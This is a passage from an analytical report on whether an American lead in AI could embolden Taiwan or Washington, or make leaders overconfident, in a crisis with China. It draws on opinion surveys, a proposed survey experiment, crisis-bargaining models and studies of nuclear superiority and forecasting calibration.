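The same report compares Taiwanese opinion with a July 2025 survey of 2,148 Americans by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Thirty-five percent of the Americans thought Taiwan should move towards independence even at the risk of provoking a war with China, more than twice the Taiwanese share. Half of the Americans preferred the status quo, compared with 73 percent of Taiwanese.

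The gap may exist because Taiwanese people would suffer most in such a war. Many Americans were unwilling to share the danger, with only 43 percent in favour of sending troops if China invaded and 38 percent in favour of a commitment to defend the island. But support for using the US Navy to break a Chinese blockade had risen ten points in a year, to 47 percent. These surveys suggest that an American president who wanted to take a harder line over Taiwan might meet less resistance from voters than a Taiwanese president would.

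The comparison is only approximate. Americans answered online and Taiwanese by telephone, and at least four in ten Americans chose "not sure" for each possible policy towards Taiwan they were asked about. People with weak opinions can change them quickly once a crisis begins or a president they support takes a side.

### From opinion to government action

Even a real shift in opinion might not change what Taipei does. Support for independence peaked in 2019 and 2020 under Tsai, who proposed no new constitution. The thresholds for amending the constitution are also so high that only an enormous shift in opinion could meet them. Ogasawara adds that no candidate can win the presidency without the votes of people who favour the status quo, which gives ambitious politicians a reason to stay close to it.

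Polls are a worse guide to smaller steps like Chen's, which a president can take without majority support. If a future American administration wanted Taipei to accept a compromise with China, its endorsement might not win over Taiwanese voters either. In an experiment in April 2022, Pan and colleagues described possible agreements between Taiwan and China to Taiwanese respondents. Telling them that the United States supported an agreement did not make it significantly more popular, and for some kinds of concession it made the agreement less popular.

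Taiwanese public opinion could also raise the risk of war without any action by Taipei. Benson and Niou write in *Public Opinion, Foreign Policy, and the Security Balance in the Taiwan Strait* that Beijing has closely watched Taiwanese views on independence since the crisis of 1995–96. If support for independence rose by ten points after an American breakthrough in AI, Chinese leaders might see this as a sign that peaceful unification was becoming less likely.

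### An experiment on an AI lead

None of these experiments told respondents anything about AI. Researchers have mostly studied choices that policymakers debate, such as whether to promise to defend Taiwan. For example, *Signaling, interests, and domestic politics*, by Fu, Lee and Park, finds that an alliance or American troops on the island would meaningfully raise Taiwanese confidence in the United States. The effect of an AI lead is harder to test because news of one could change several beliefs at once. A voter might conclude that China will not attack, that the United States is likelier to intervene, or that Taiwan would suffer less damage in a war.

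An experiment could separate these beliefs. Researchers would give each of 3,750 randomly sampled Taiwanese adults one of three short news reports. In the first, analysts judge that American AI would let defenders find and sink most of an invasion fleet. In the second, they attribute the same advantage to more submarines and missiles, to test whether AI matters more than military strength in general. The third, a control, describes no American advantage. Each report would end with one of three statements from the American president: no comment on defending Taiwan, a promise to defend it whatever happens, or a promise that lapses if Taipei provokes the attack.

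About 1,250 people would then read each description of American strength, enough to give a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 25 to 30 percent. The 2020 experiment with aircraft maps was too small to detect such a rise reliably. Comparing the effect of AI under different presidential statements would take a larger sample.

Respondents would first estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that China would attack if Taiwan adopted a new constitution, the chance that the United States would intervene, and the share of Taiwan's losses that American help would prevent. They would then answer the usual question on independence and unification, as worded in Duke University's *2025 Taiwan National Security Studies Survey*, which separates declaring independence as soon as possible from moving towards it later. Researchers should also ask about particular acts, such as a new constitution within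 two years, a symbolic referendum or a cut in defence spending, and tell respondents plainly that each might lead to war.

Emboldenment would be the likely explanation if the AI report raised support for a new constitution mainly among people who now thought an attack less likely. Moral hazard would be the better explanation if support rose because people expected more American help, and the rise disappeared when the promise of help was conditional. To test for overconfidence, researchers could then tell half the respondents that a lead in AI models is weak evidence of which side's drones would win, and see whether support fell.

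A second interview a month later would show whether any effect lasted. The same reports should also go to Taiwanese legislators and party officials, and to a sample of Americans, with questions about sending Taiwan more arms or refusing a compromise in a crisis.

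## Emboldenment: whether superiority makes the stronger state take more risks in a crisis

In the 2025 surveys, Americans were more willing than Taiwanese people to risk war for Taiwan's independence. An American president also faces fewer legal obstacles than a Taiwanese one, and can send a carrier into the strait, promise to defend the island or reject a compromise without winning a referendum.

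An AI lead emboldens an American president if he would run a greater risk of war with the lead than without it, given the same goals and the same Chinese move. Aggression he would have shown without the lead doesn't count as emboldenment.

### What a stronger state might do

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden gain in strength. In *Beyond Emboldenment*, Bell (2015) distinguishes six kinds of behaviour that these weapons can make easier. The last column of the table extends his scheme to an American lead in AI.

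| Behaviour | Meaning | Possible American example over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pursuing an existing goal more belligerently | Threatening to sink Chinese ships unless exercises near Taiwan stop |
| Expansion | Taking on wider goals | Deciding that Taiwan must stay separate from China for good |
| Independence | Acting against an ally's wishes | Rejecting a compromise that Japan wants |
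| Bolstering | Strengthening an ally or friend | Sending Taiwan more missiles |
| Steadfastness | Backing down less readily when challenged | Escorting freighters through a Chinese blockade |
| Compromise | Accepting less in an existing dispute | Trading some arms sales for fewer Chinese missiles |

Any of the first five could involve emboldenment, if a president accepted more risk because he felt stronger. Expansion differs from the others because it changes what a crisis is about. After the Inchon landing in September 1950 turned the Korean War in America's favour, the Truman administration went from defending South Korea to trying to unify the peninsula. China, which had stayed out until then, sent in its army. An American president who came to want Taiwan's permanent separation would likewise ask Beijing to give up much more than one who wanted to preserve the status quo.

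Steadfastness is harder to judge because the other side makes the first move. In March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before the island's presidential election, and President Clinton responded by sending two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Readiness to respond this way may deter a challenge, but it makes a crisis longer and more dangerous if the challenge comes anyway.

Bell tested his scheme on Britain, which got the bomb in the 1950s. He found that it became more steadfast, did more to bolster junior allies and acted more independently of the United States, but did not become more aggressive, expand its aims or compromise more. *The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons*, a published response to Bell, argues that steadfastness, bolstering and independence are very hard to tell apart from aggression in practice. It also argues that Bell's own evidence shows the bomb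 led Britain to authorize aggression, at least for limited aims and over the short term. The same disagreement would arise over Taiwan if the United States sent a convoy through a blockade, which Washington would see as steadfastness and Beijing as aggression.

Pakistan behaved quite differently from Britain, which was trying to hold on to what it had. Pakistan wanted territory that India controlled, and a year after its nuclear tests of 1998 it sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir, into the Kargil area, apparently expecting its weapons to limit India's response. New strength seems to have made each government freer to pursue what it already wanted. If that holds for AI, an American president who wants only to preserve the status quo would use a lead mainly to support allies and stand firm when challenged, while one who wants to change the status quo over Taiwan would be more dangerous.

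### Capability, opportunity and interest

A country with better forces might use them more often simply because it can. This is difficult to test, because governments also build forces for the wars they expect to fight. In *A Very Sharp Sword*, Fordham (2004) tried to separate the two explanations for the United States and found that greater military capabilities did increase how often it used force. Past uses of force influenced what it built, but he found only weak evidence that leaders could anticipate their current needs. That makes it less likely that they had just built the forces they needed for conflicts they already planned.

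Fordham's result is some of the most direct evidence that strength makes Washington more willing to fight. He also found that a shift towards fewer, more valuable weapons and better-paid personnel had weakened the link between military spending and the use of force. A president may hesitate to risk a ship that took six years to build. If AI let the United States replace some of those ships with thousands of cheap drones, presidents could become less hesitant, though this extrapolates from a study of older forces.

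But how often a country fights does not show how much risk it takes. Strong states tend to face weaker opponents, so their extra fights may be the safe ones. The American invasion of Grenada in 1983 counts as a use of force, but officials in Washington saw no risk of losing.

How often a country fights also depends on whether it has an opportunity, such as a hostile act or an opponent without a powerful friend, and an interest that seems worth fighting for. Superiority, opportunity and interests all changed for the United States after the Cold War. Its lead over other militaries grew, the Soviet Union no longer protected smaller states, and American officials began to want more. Brookings' *Force and Foreign Policy Revisited* describes how strategies that had reserved force for vital interests or the lives of citizens were replaced by doctrines for countering threats to interests around the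 world, a change that counts as expansion in Bell's terms.

Having a strong military can also make leaders want to use it. In 1993, when General Colin Powell was sceptical about intervening in Bosnia, Madeleine Albright asked him what the point was of having "this superb military" if the United States couldn't use it. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025), which recounts the exchange, connects American primacy to an ambition to remake the world, and says the attacks of September 2001 turned that ambition into a campaign to overthrow hostile regimes. Defense Priorities is not a neutral source, because it favours a more restrained foreign policy. But even its account gives the attacks a large part in what followed, and they gave the United States a new interest without adding to its capability.

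Monica Toft, whose Military Intervention Project compiled a long-run record of American interventions, says in Tufts Now's *U.S. Foreign Policy Increasingly Relies on Military Interventions* (2023) that the United States has become more hostile while other states have been de-escalating. This fits the idea that dominance encourages the use of force, but the trend could also be due to terrorism or to a foreign policy elite that had grown used to intervening.

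Superiority can also lead to wars that the stronger state hoped to avoid. Monteiro (2010), in *Why U.S. Power Does Not Deter Challenges*, notes that Slobodan Milosevic, the Taliban and Saddam Hussein all defied American threats, although the far stronger Soviet Union had withdrawn its missiles from Cuba. He thinks the weak states doubted they would be safe even if they complied. The Stimson Center's *Defining Moment* similarly describes how American threats after 1989 often failed and the United States then had to fight. Half a million troops in the region did not persuade Saddam to leave Kuwait in 1991. A president who expects Beijing to give way because of America's lead in AI could therefore threaten China to avoid a war, and then have to choose between fighting and backing down in public.

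None of those opponents could do much harm to the United States itself, while Washington, as Monteiro notes, could badly damage any regime that defied it. China has nuclear missiles that can reach American cities, so the wars of the 1990s and 2000s are a poor guide to how boldly a president would act against it. But they do suggest what might happen if leaders came to believe that AI would let the United States fight China with nearly as little harm to itself.

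### When fewer Americans would die

Drones are the usual example of technology that makes using force less risky. A president who can attack without risking pilots has one less reason not to. The 2011 war in Libya shows how lower risk to Americans can also weaken a legal check. A 1973 law generally requires a president to end American involvement in hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves it. The Obama administration argued that the American part in the air campaign, which included drone strikes, did not count as "hostilities". One of its reasons was that no Americans had died and few were likely to.

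Losing a drone is also easier to accept than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said the strike might have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have found it much harder to call off the strike if an American pilot had died. Drones may therefore make a government more willing both to enter a confrontation and to back out of it.

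China might behave the same way toward American machines. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. China would hardly have tried this with a crewed submarine. If both countries filled the strait with drones, there might be more clashes but fewer that either side felt it had to avenge.

The RAND dissertation's survey of Russians suggests that robotic weapons do not necessarily make voters more warlike. But a president may be able to go to war as long as voters do not object, and they are less likely to object to sending uncrewed ships through a blockade than to sending crewed ships, on which thousands of sailors could drown.

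This applies mainly to the early stages of a crisis. Uncrewed ships would save American lives in the strait, but they would not protect the crews and families at American bases in Japan and Guam, which China would probably attack in a large war.

### Brinkmanship and critical risk

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a country can pressure a nuclear-armed opponent when neither side would choose nuclear war. It can do something that might escalate beyond either side's control, such as sending warships close to the opponent's fleet, and leave the opponent to decide whether to let the danger grow. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the shared risk of war to make the other side back down first.

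Seibt (2026), an American army strategist, applies the idea to Taiwan, arguing that fear of uncontrolled escalation could restrain both the United States and China, even if one of them believed it had a military advantage. But he calls reliance on this fear deeply unsatisfying and ultimately unsustainable, because it depends on how Chinese leaders judge the danger. He also mentions analysts who think China could exploit the same fear by threatening to strike the American homeland.

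How long a government holds out depends on its critical risk, the highest chance of war it will accept before yielding. Suppose that Washington either prevails or ends up at war if it refuses to yield. Let *G* be its gain from prevailing and *L* its loss from a war, both measured against conceding, and let *p* be the chance of war. It should hold out as long as

(1 − *p*) · *G* > *p* · *L*, or *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

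A state's critical risk, the highest chance of war it will accept, is *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is its gain and *L* is its loss from war. With a gain of 10 and a war loss of 90, Washington accepts up to a 10 percent chance of war. If an AI lead cuts the loss to 40, that limit rises to 20 percent. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative.

Now imagine that the chance of war rises as more ships and aircraft enter the strait, until one government reaches its limit and yields.

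| Beijing's critical risk | Without an AI lead | With an AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Washington yields at 10% | Washington yields at 20% |
| 15% | Washington yields at 10% | Beijing yields at 15% |
| 5% | Beijing yields at 5% | Beijing yields at 5% |
| 12%, or 6% if the lead frightens it | Washington yields at 10% | Beijing yields at 6% |

If Beijing would accept a 30 percent chance of war, the lead makes the crisis twice as dangerous and Washington still loses. If Beijing would accept 15 percent, the lead lets Washington win, but at a higher risk than before. If Beijing would accept only 5 percent, the crisis ends early and Washington's boldness makes no difference. The lead reduces the danger only when it makes Beijing more cautious, as in the last row, and cautious enough to yield before the crisis reaches the point where it would have ended without the lead.

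Neither government knows the other's limit, and each has reason to exaggerate its own. If they did know, the one with the lower limit could concede at once and neither would run any risk. A president can also reach the 20 percent limit by mistake, if he puts the harm from a war at 40 when it would really be 90.

People in Taiwan would be the most exposed to the extra risk, but they might have no say in it. If an American lead raised the highest risk of war Washington would accept from 10 to 20 percent, but cut its loss in a war from 90 to 40, its expected loss at that limit would fall from 9 to 8. Holding out for longer would then look no worse to the White House. If Taiwan would lose 100 in a war either way, its expected loss would rise from 10 to 20.

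The risk of war Washington would accept depends as much on what it stands to gain as on its strength. If Taiwan's chip factories became so important to American AI that the gain from prevailing doubled to 20, Washington would accept a 33 percent chance of war with the lead. If the United States learned to make those chips at home and the gain fell to 4, it would accept only 9 percent, slightly less than without the lead, so an American government far ahead in AI could still be no bolder over Taiwan.

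The effect also depends on which losses AI would prevent. Suppose 80 of the original 90 came from the danger of nuclear war and 10 from lost ships, aircraft and bases. A lead that eliminated all the conventional losses would then raise Washington's limit only from 10 to 11 percent. An AI lead would make a sensible president much bolder only if it also reduced the nuclear danger, or if he gave that danger little thought.

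### Whether superiority wins nuclear crises

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, uses similar reasoning to argue that a state with a larger nuclear arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war than it otherwise would, so it can run a greater risk and is more likely to win a crisis. If he is right, emboldenment is an advantage, because the stronger side wins more often partly by being more willing to risk nuclear war.

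Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, counting each state's confrontation with an opponent as one observation, for a total of 52. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals in 53 percent of their observations, compared with 15 percent for states with the smaller one. The result held when he controlled for conventional strength and for how states enter crises.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann had studied another set of cases, demands to change the status quo backed by a threat of force, and reached a different conclusion. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than other states when they made such demands. They argue that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory, and that the harm to a state from carrying out a nuclear threat would usually outweigh the value of what is in dispute.

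*Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) also criticizes Kroenig's method. He counts the Cuban missile crisis twice, as an American victory and as a Soviet defeat, which makes 20 crises look like more evidence than they are. He also compares the Soviet arsenal with those of Britain and France separately, although the United States had promised to defend both. The Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin crisis of 1961 against a coalition with more nuclear weapons, but Kroenig codes this as four observations in which the superior side won. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared.

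Kroenig answered in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that allies do not always act together. In the Suez crisis of 1956, for example, Washington pressed Britain and France to withdraw. His main results held when he left out states with a nuclear-armed protector. He also gave figures that counted each crisis only once. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the 20 crises, and at least one inferior state did in 20 percent.

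Those percentages work out to 11 and 4 crises. If no crisis appears in both groups and superiority made no difference, a split at least this uneven among 15 crises would still happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. This simple test leaves out Kroenig's statistical controls, but it shows that 20 crises can't prove much.

Later work has mostly contradicted his finding. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, finds that the result does not hold under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model. Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* describes another re-analysis, by the political scientist David Logan, in which superiority did not significantly affect who won. Logan also showed that the size of a stockpile is a poor measure of usable strength. In one year the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads, but barely half were on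 missiles or bombers. Rankings of AI models are a poor measure of military strength for the same reason.

Critics dispute the theory as well as the statistics. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that Kroenig has not answered the older argument that superiority means little once each side can destroy the other. Even if the enemy would lose more cities, a president who would lose New York and Los Angeles has little reason to feel bold. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further and calls the policies built on nuclear superiority dangerous.

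Part of the disagreement may come from which disputes become crises. According to *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, the state with more weapons is more likely to win when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when they are very unequal. A much weaker state would normally give in before a crisis began, because it could not survive a nuclear war. It enters a crisis only if giving in would also threaten its existence, and then it will accept great risk.

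For example, a very strong state might have 100 disputes with much weaker ones. In 80 of them, the weaker state cares little about the issue and gives in without a crisis. In the other 20, it cares a great deal, a crisis follows, and the strong state wins 10. A researcher who studied only the crises would find that the strong state won half the time, although it got its way in 90 of the 100 disputes.

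A crisis over Taiwan's formal independence would probably belong among the 20. The United States has a far larger arsenal than China, although the Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites estimates that China's grew by 17 percent in one year. If Chinese leaders believed that accepting independence would end Communist Party rule, they would resemble the weak state that enters a crisis even though it is likely to lose. An American president who had watched Beijing give way on smaller issues could easily conclude, wrongly, that it would give way on independence too.

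Superiority does not seem to prevent crises from starting either. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2023) finds that nuclear-armed states are no less likely to start a crisis with an opponent that has a larger arsenal. This counts against the hope that an American lead would intimidate China so much that Washington's boldness wouldn't matter. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) cautions against any general rule, since nuclear crises work in different ways and the findings depend on which ones a researcher includes.

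An AI lead would probably give the United States a conventional advantage at first, so *Threading the Needle* (2025) may be a better guide than the research on warheads. It argues that one nuclear power can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory. The first would have to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear escalation, and that restraint makes winning harder. The target can make it harder still by threatening to use nuclear weapons early. Such opportunities should therefore be rare. American drones might destroy an invasion fleet most easily if they could also strike radars and missile launchers on the Chinese mainland, but those strikes would be among the most likely to bring a nuclear response.

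### Why a stronger America might be more patient

Superiority may well make Washington calmer. A president who believes American forces could sink an invasion fleet at any time does not have to respond to every Chinese exercise. If he doubts it, he may feel he has to act early, by sending carriers or putting troops on the island before China can move. A weaker United States might therefore take more provocative steps than a stronger one.

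Strength also gives a government more choices short of war. If AI could guide supplies through a blockade or restore Taiwan's networks after a cyberattack, a president could help the island without launching strikes. He could also accept a small setback, because it would not convince anyone that the United States was in decline. In Bell's scheme, superiority can make compromise easier, because a country that expects to stay ahead can more safely make concessions.

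A growing lead would also give an American president a reason to wait. Trump's conduct gives this argument some support, since he has boasted of leading China in AI and has also held back arms for Taiwan.

Weak or declining states have also taken very dangerous risks. Japan knew that American industry was far larger than its own when it attacked the United States in 1941. It attacked anyway because an oil embargo was draining its reserves and it expected to be weaker later. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's inferiority in long-range weapons. In October 1969, Richard Nixon was frustrated that the war in Vietnam was going badly, and the Soviet arsenal was catching up with the American one. He secretly put nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into helping him end the war.

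These cases show that weakness can be dangerous, but strength may be dangerous too. Dwight Eisenhower had an enormous nuclear advantage in March 1955, during the first crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, when he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". He did not use them, but he was willing to threaten nuclear war over small islands that his secretary of state had thought indefensible. Without that advantage, he might have been more careful about what he said.

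The argument from patience also depends on the lead lasting, and the apparent gap changed a great deal within 2026. If a president believed that China would soon catch up, he would expect to lose his advantage by waiting, and he might try to settle Taiwan's future while he was still ahead. The Berlin blockade is a somewhat reassuring precedent. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it knew the monopoly would end, but it answered the Soviet blockade with an airlift instead of an armed convoy.

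Even a patient president could make a crisis worse. If he expects better terms in two years, he has less reason to accept what Beijing offers today, and he may think refusing is cautious because he hasn't sent any ships. If Chinese leaders also expected his position to improve, they would have to choose between fighting now and accepting worse terms later.

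## Overconfidence: how leaders misjudge their chances and what AI adds

A president who turns down Beijing's offer because he expects better terms in two years could be right. If war follows, that does not prove he misjudged his chances, because a correct estimate of an 80 percent chance of peace still leaves a 20 percent chance of war.

Overconfidence means being more hopeful about one's chances, or more certain of a judgment, than the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a 60 percent chance that AI-guided drones would stop a Chinese invasion fleet, a president who puts it at 85 percent is too hopeful. If the evidence supports a 70 percent chance that China would disable American bases in Japan on the first day of a war, an admiral who puts it at 95 percent is pessimistic but also too certain. He might press for a dangerous early move that the evidence does not justify.

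Justified confidence can lead to war too, but better information would restrain only a leader who had the odds wrong.

### How false hope leads to war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If they agreed, the weaker could give the stronger roughly what it would win by fighting, and both would avoid the losses. Van Evera builds on this idea in *Causes of War*, arguing that false hopes of victory draw countries into wars they would have avoided if they had foreseen defeat. False hopes also lead countries to enter more crises and behave more recklessly during them. Underestimating the cost of a war has similar effects.

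Leaders who think they are stronger often assume that the other side knows it. They then treat a real threat as a bluff, because they think an opponent who expects to lose won't fight. An American president who trusted AI to give the United States the advantage might therefore dismiss Chinese warnings about a new Taiwanese constitution until China attacked, without ever having wanted a war.

Van Evera examines five causes of war and considers false optimism the only one that is common in reality. He thinks the others, such as a large advantage for whoever strikes first, are rare, though leaders often imagine them. But he surveyed thirty wars and openly ignored the usual advice to study cases of peace as well. Leaders may be just as optimistic in crises that end without war, so his cases do not show how much false optimism raises the risk of war.

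Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception, thought military optimism especially dangerous in leaders who were otherwise pessimistic. He argued that a country is most likely to strike if it thinks it can win now, sees little hope of a good settlement and expects its position to get worse. He added that this pessimism may itself cause the military optimism, since leaders who dread the future have a motive to believe that they can win now. Similarly, an American president who expected China to catch up in AI within a year might persuade himself that the American lead was decisive while it lasted.

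### Can both sides rationally expect to win?

Two governments may both expect to do well in a war because they are overconfident, or because each has information the other lacks. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the problem with an example in which two countries divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole sum, at a cost of $20 each. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gave each more than $30. But if each is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

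In this example, the two sides can't agree once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent, for instance if each puts its chance at 71 percent. If AI cut one side's expected cost of fighting from $20 to $5, less overconfidence would be enough to cause a war, because the total would only have to exceed 125 percent, for instance 63 percent each.

Fearon gives three reasons why two governments' estimates might conflict. National feeling may distort them, military analysts may disagree about what the same new technology will do in battle, or each government may know things about its own forces that the other does not. He counts only the last as fully rational. Even then, the governments could share what they know, but Fearon argues that they have reasons to mislead each other. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it so that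 the enemy cannot prepare.

He illustrates this with the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and so were most European observers. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew better than anyone how much its own army had improved. Russia did not want a war in Asia, but it refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan did attack, and it won the war. Washington could make Russia's mistake if it treated a visible lead in AI as proof that Beijing will give way.

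Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, doubt that private information can make two rational governments fight out of optimism alone. They describe a bet between Alice and Bob, who each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice should not bet on a 4, even though three of Bob's six possible numbers are lower and only two are higher. Bob would not agree to bet with a 3 or less, so the best she can do is tie. Once both players see that neither will bet on a 4, the same reasoning rules out a 5, and then a 6, because two players who bet only on a 6 would always tie and lose the fee.

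An opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that it is stronger than one thought. Fey and Ramsay prove that two rational governments that start from the same beliefs cannot both choose war out of optimism if either can get a peaceful settlement by asking for one. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if the governments start from different beliefs that private information doesn't explain. AI makes such differences more likely, because neither government has seen a war between two countries with advanced AI, so each can rely on its own assumptions about how one would go.

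Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that no country can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight than accept the terms. In their model, one government makes an offer without knowing whether the other is strong or weak. A generous offer would certainly keep the peace but would concede too much to a weak opponent. So the first government may rationally make a small offer and accept some risk of war.

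Suppose that China would win a war over a disputed point 60 percent of the time if it had found an answer to American AI, and 30 percent of the time if it had not. Each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. By Slantchev and Tarar's formula, Washington should make the generous offer only if it thinks the chance that China has found an answer is above 60 percent. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it will make the small offer and accept a 20 percent risk of war. If the true chance is 50 percent, so is the risk of war, which is two and a half times the risk Washington meant to take.

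In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay reply that only one side in this model has private information, so the optimism is not mutual. They show that when either side can start a war, the possibility that just one is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war. For Taiwan, this means that an overconfident Washington could be dangerous even if Beijing judged its own chances perfectly. The dice game also suggests that if Chinese leaders who know about the American lead still seem ready to fight, an American president should ask what they know that he doesn't before he decides they are bluffing.

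### How well people judge their chances

In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues published an experiment, *Overconfidence in wargames*, in which about 200 people played the leaders of countries disputing a diamond-rich border. Before starting, the players predicted their rank among all the players. The average prediction was above the middle of the ranking, where accurate predictions would have averaged the middle. Those who expected to do best were more likely to attack.

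This is evidence of the hopeful kind of overconfidence and links it to aggression. It does not prove that one caused the other, since some people may be both boastful and warlike. The players were also not officials and had little to lose. Johnson's team did not test whether training would help.

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officials, both military officers and civilians, from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. They made up nearly all of those assigned to courses at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true. One concerned whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some officials gave percentages, and others chose from a list of phrases that American intelligence analysts use. Together they made 63,130 estimates.

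| What officials said about a statement | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| 90 percent likely | about 58% |
| 10 percent likely | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Officials were wrong more than a quarter of the time even when they claimed complete certainty. Friedman scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Calling a statement 90 percent likely scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering "50 percent" to every question would have scored 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and about two thirds of them would have done better by answering "50 percent" every time. They did know something, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit by being too sure. Making every estimate less certain would have improved the scores of 96 percent of them.

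Friedman gave some officials, chosen at random, about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier groups had been, and their scores improved. They averaged 0.274 (lower is better), compared with 0.291 for those who had not seen it, almost entirely because they became more cautious. That is still worse than the score for answering "50 percent" every time. Each official took the survey only once, so the study couldn't show whether the improvement lasted, and it might have faded within weeks.

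Friedman's study is mainly evidence that officials are too certain, which can make them too gloomy as well as too hopeful. But he also found that they were too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. When he gave half of a group a statement and the other half its opposite, the average probabilities they assigned added up to 110 percent instead of 100. A president who asks whether American AI would stop an invasion may therefore hear a more hopeful answer than one who asks whether the invasion would succeed. Putting the two questions to separate groups of advisers would show him some of the bias.

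In a crisis, such errors could lead a president to run a much higher risk of war than intended. Suppose a president would accept a 20 percent risk of war, and an adviser is 90 percent sure that Beijing will back down. The president sees a 10 percent risk and holds firm. If the adviser were no better calibrated than Friedman's officials, the real risk would be about 42 percent.

That comparison is probably too harsh on governments, since officials put more work into a crisis than into a survey. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the forecasts too cautious. Another study, of 199 American intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation, found that the judgments were overconfident at first but became less so over time. But leaders do not always rely on careful analysis. Friedman notes that senior officials under George W. Bush made little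 systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and assumed that American forces could easily stabilize the country.

The Bush administration was largely right to be optimistic about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, since Baghdad fell within weeks, but it was wrong about what would follow. American leaders could make a similar mistake over Taiwan if they judged correctly that AI would help them sink an invasion fleet but assumed that this would end the war. China could still blockade the island, fire missiles at it or build another fleet.

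### Why an AI lead is easy to misjudge

Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, and the rankings they have can change even when the technology does not. A president who saw the best Chinese model drop to twelfth place in late 2026 without knowing that the test had changed might think the American lead had suddenly grown.

The scores also don't measure the chance of stopping an invasion, which would require American forces to find the ships, keep their networks running and have enough missiles within range. If the chances of these were 60, 70 and 60 percent, and independent of one another, the chance of managing all three would be about 25 percent. If AI raised the chance of finding the ships to 90 percent, the overall chance would rise to about 38 percent. If China then jammed the networks, so that they survived only half the time, it would fall to 27 percent.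 A leader who had watched an impressive demonstration of the new sensors might remember the 90 percent and overestimate the chance of stopping the invasion.

Officials usually learn to judge uncertainty by finding out when they were wrong. Friedman suggests that they are overconfident partly because they rarely get such feedback. They have had none about AI in a war between great powers. Exercises can show whether a drone finds a target ship, but not whether Chinese commanders are saving a countermeasure for a war.

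Some of the lead may also be secret. If American AI had found a way into Chinese military networks, Washington could not prove it to Beijing without revealing what to fix. Chinese leaders would keep overestimating their own strength, while American leaders might expect them to behave as if they knew about the weakness. The Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes the same problem in a model of secret alliances, where a country underestimates an opponent because it does not know about the opponent's allies.

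A lead can also disappear without the leader knowing. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived. If China had copied an American targeting model, it could test its decoys against the copy until they fooled it. American officials would still see the model's excellent test results, and would not learn of the theft until the decoys worked in battle.

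### When leaders take advice from AI

An American lead would probably give better AI to White House officials as well as to forces in the strait. Officials who ask an AI system how Beijing will respond may trust the answer too much, especially in a crisis, when they have too much data and too little time. Rendall and colleagues warn of this and add that adversaries can manipulate AI systems and that models trained on human data can inherit human biases.

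How much people defer to AI varies with how much they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults, but a senior official who has had a few briefings on AI may well be in the group most likely to rely on it too heavily.

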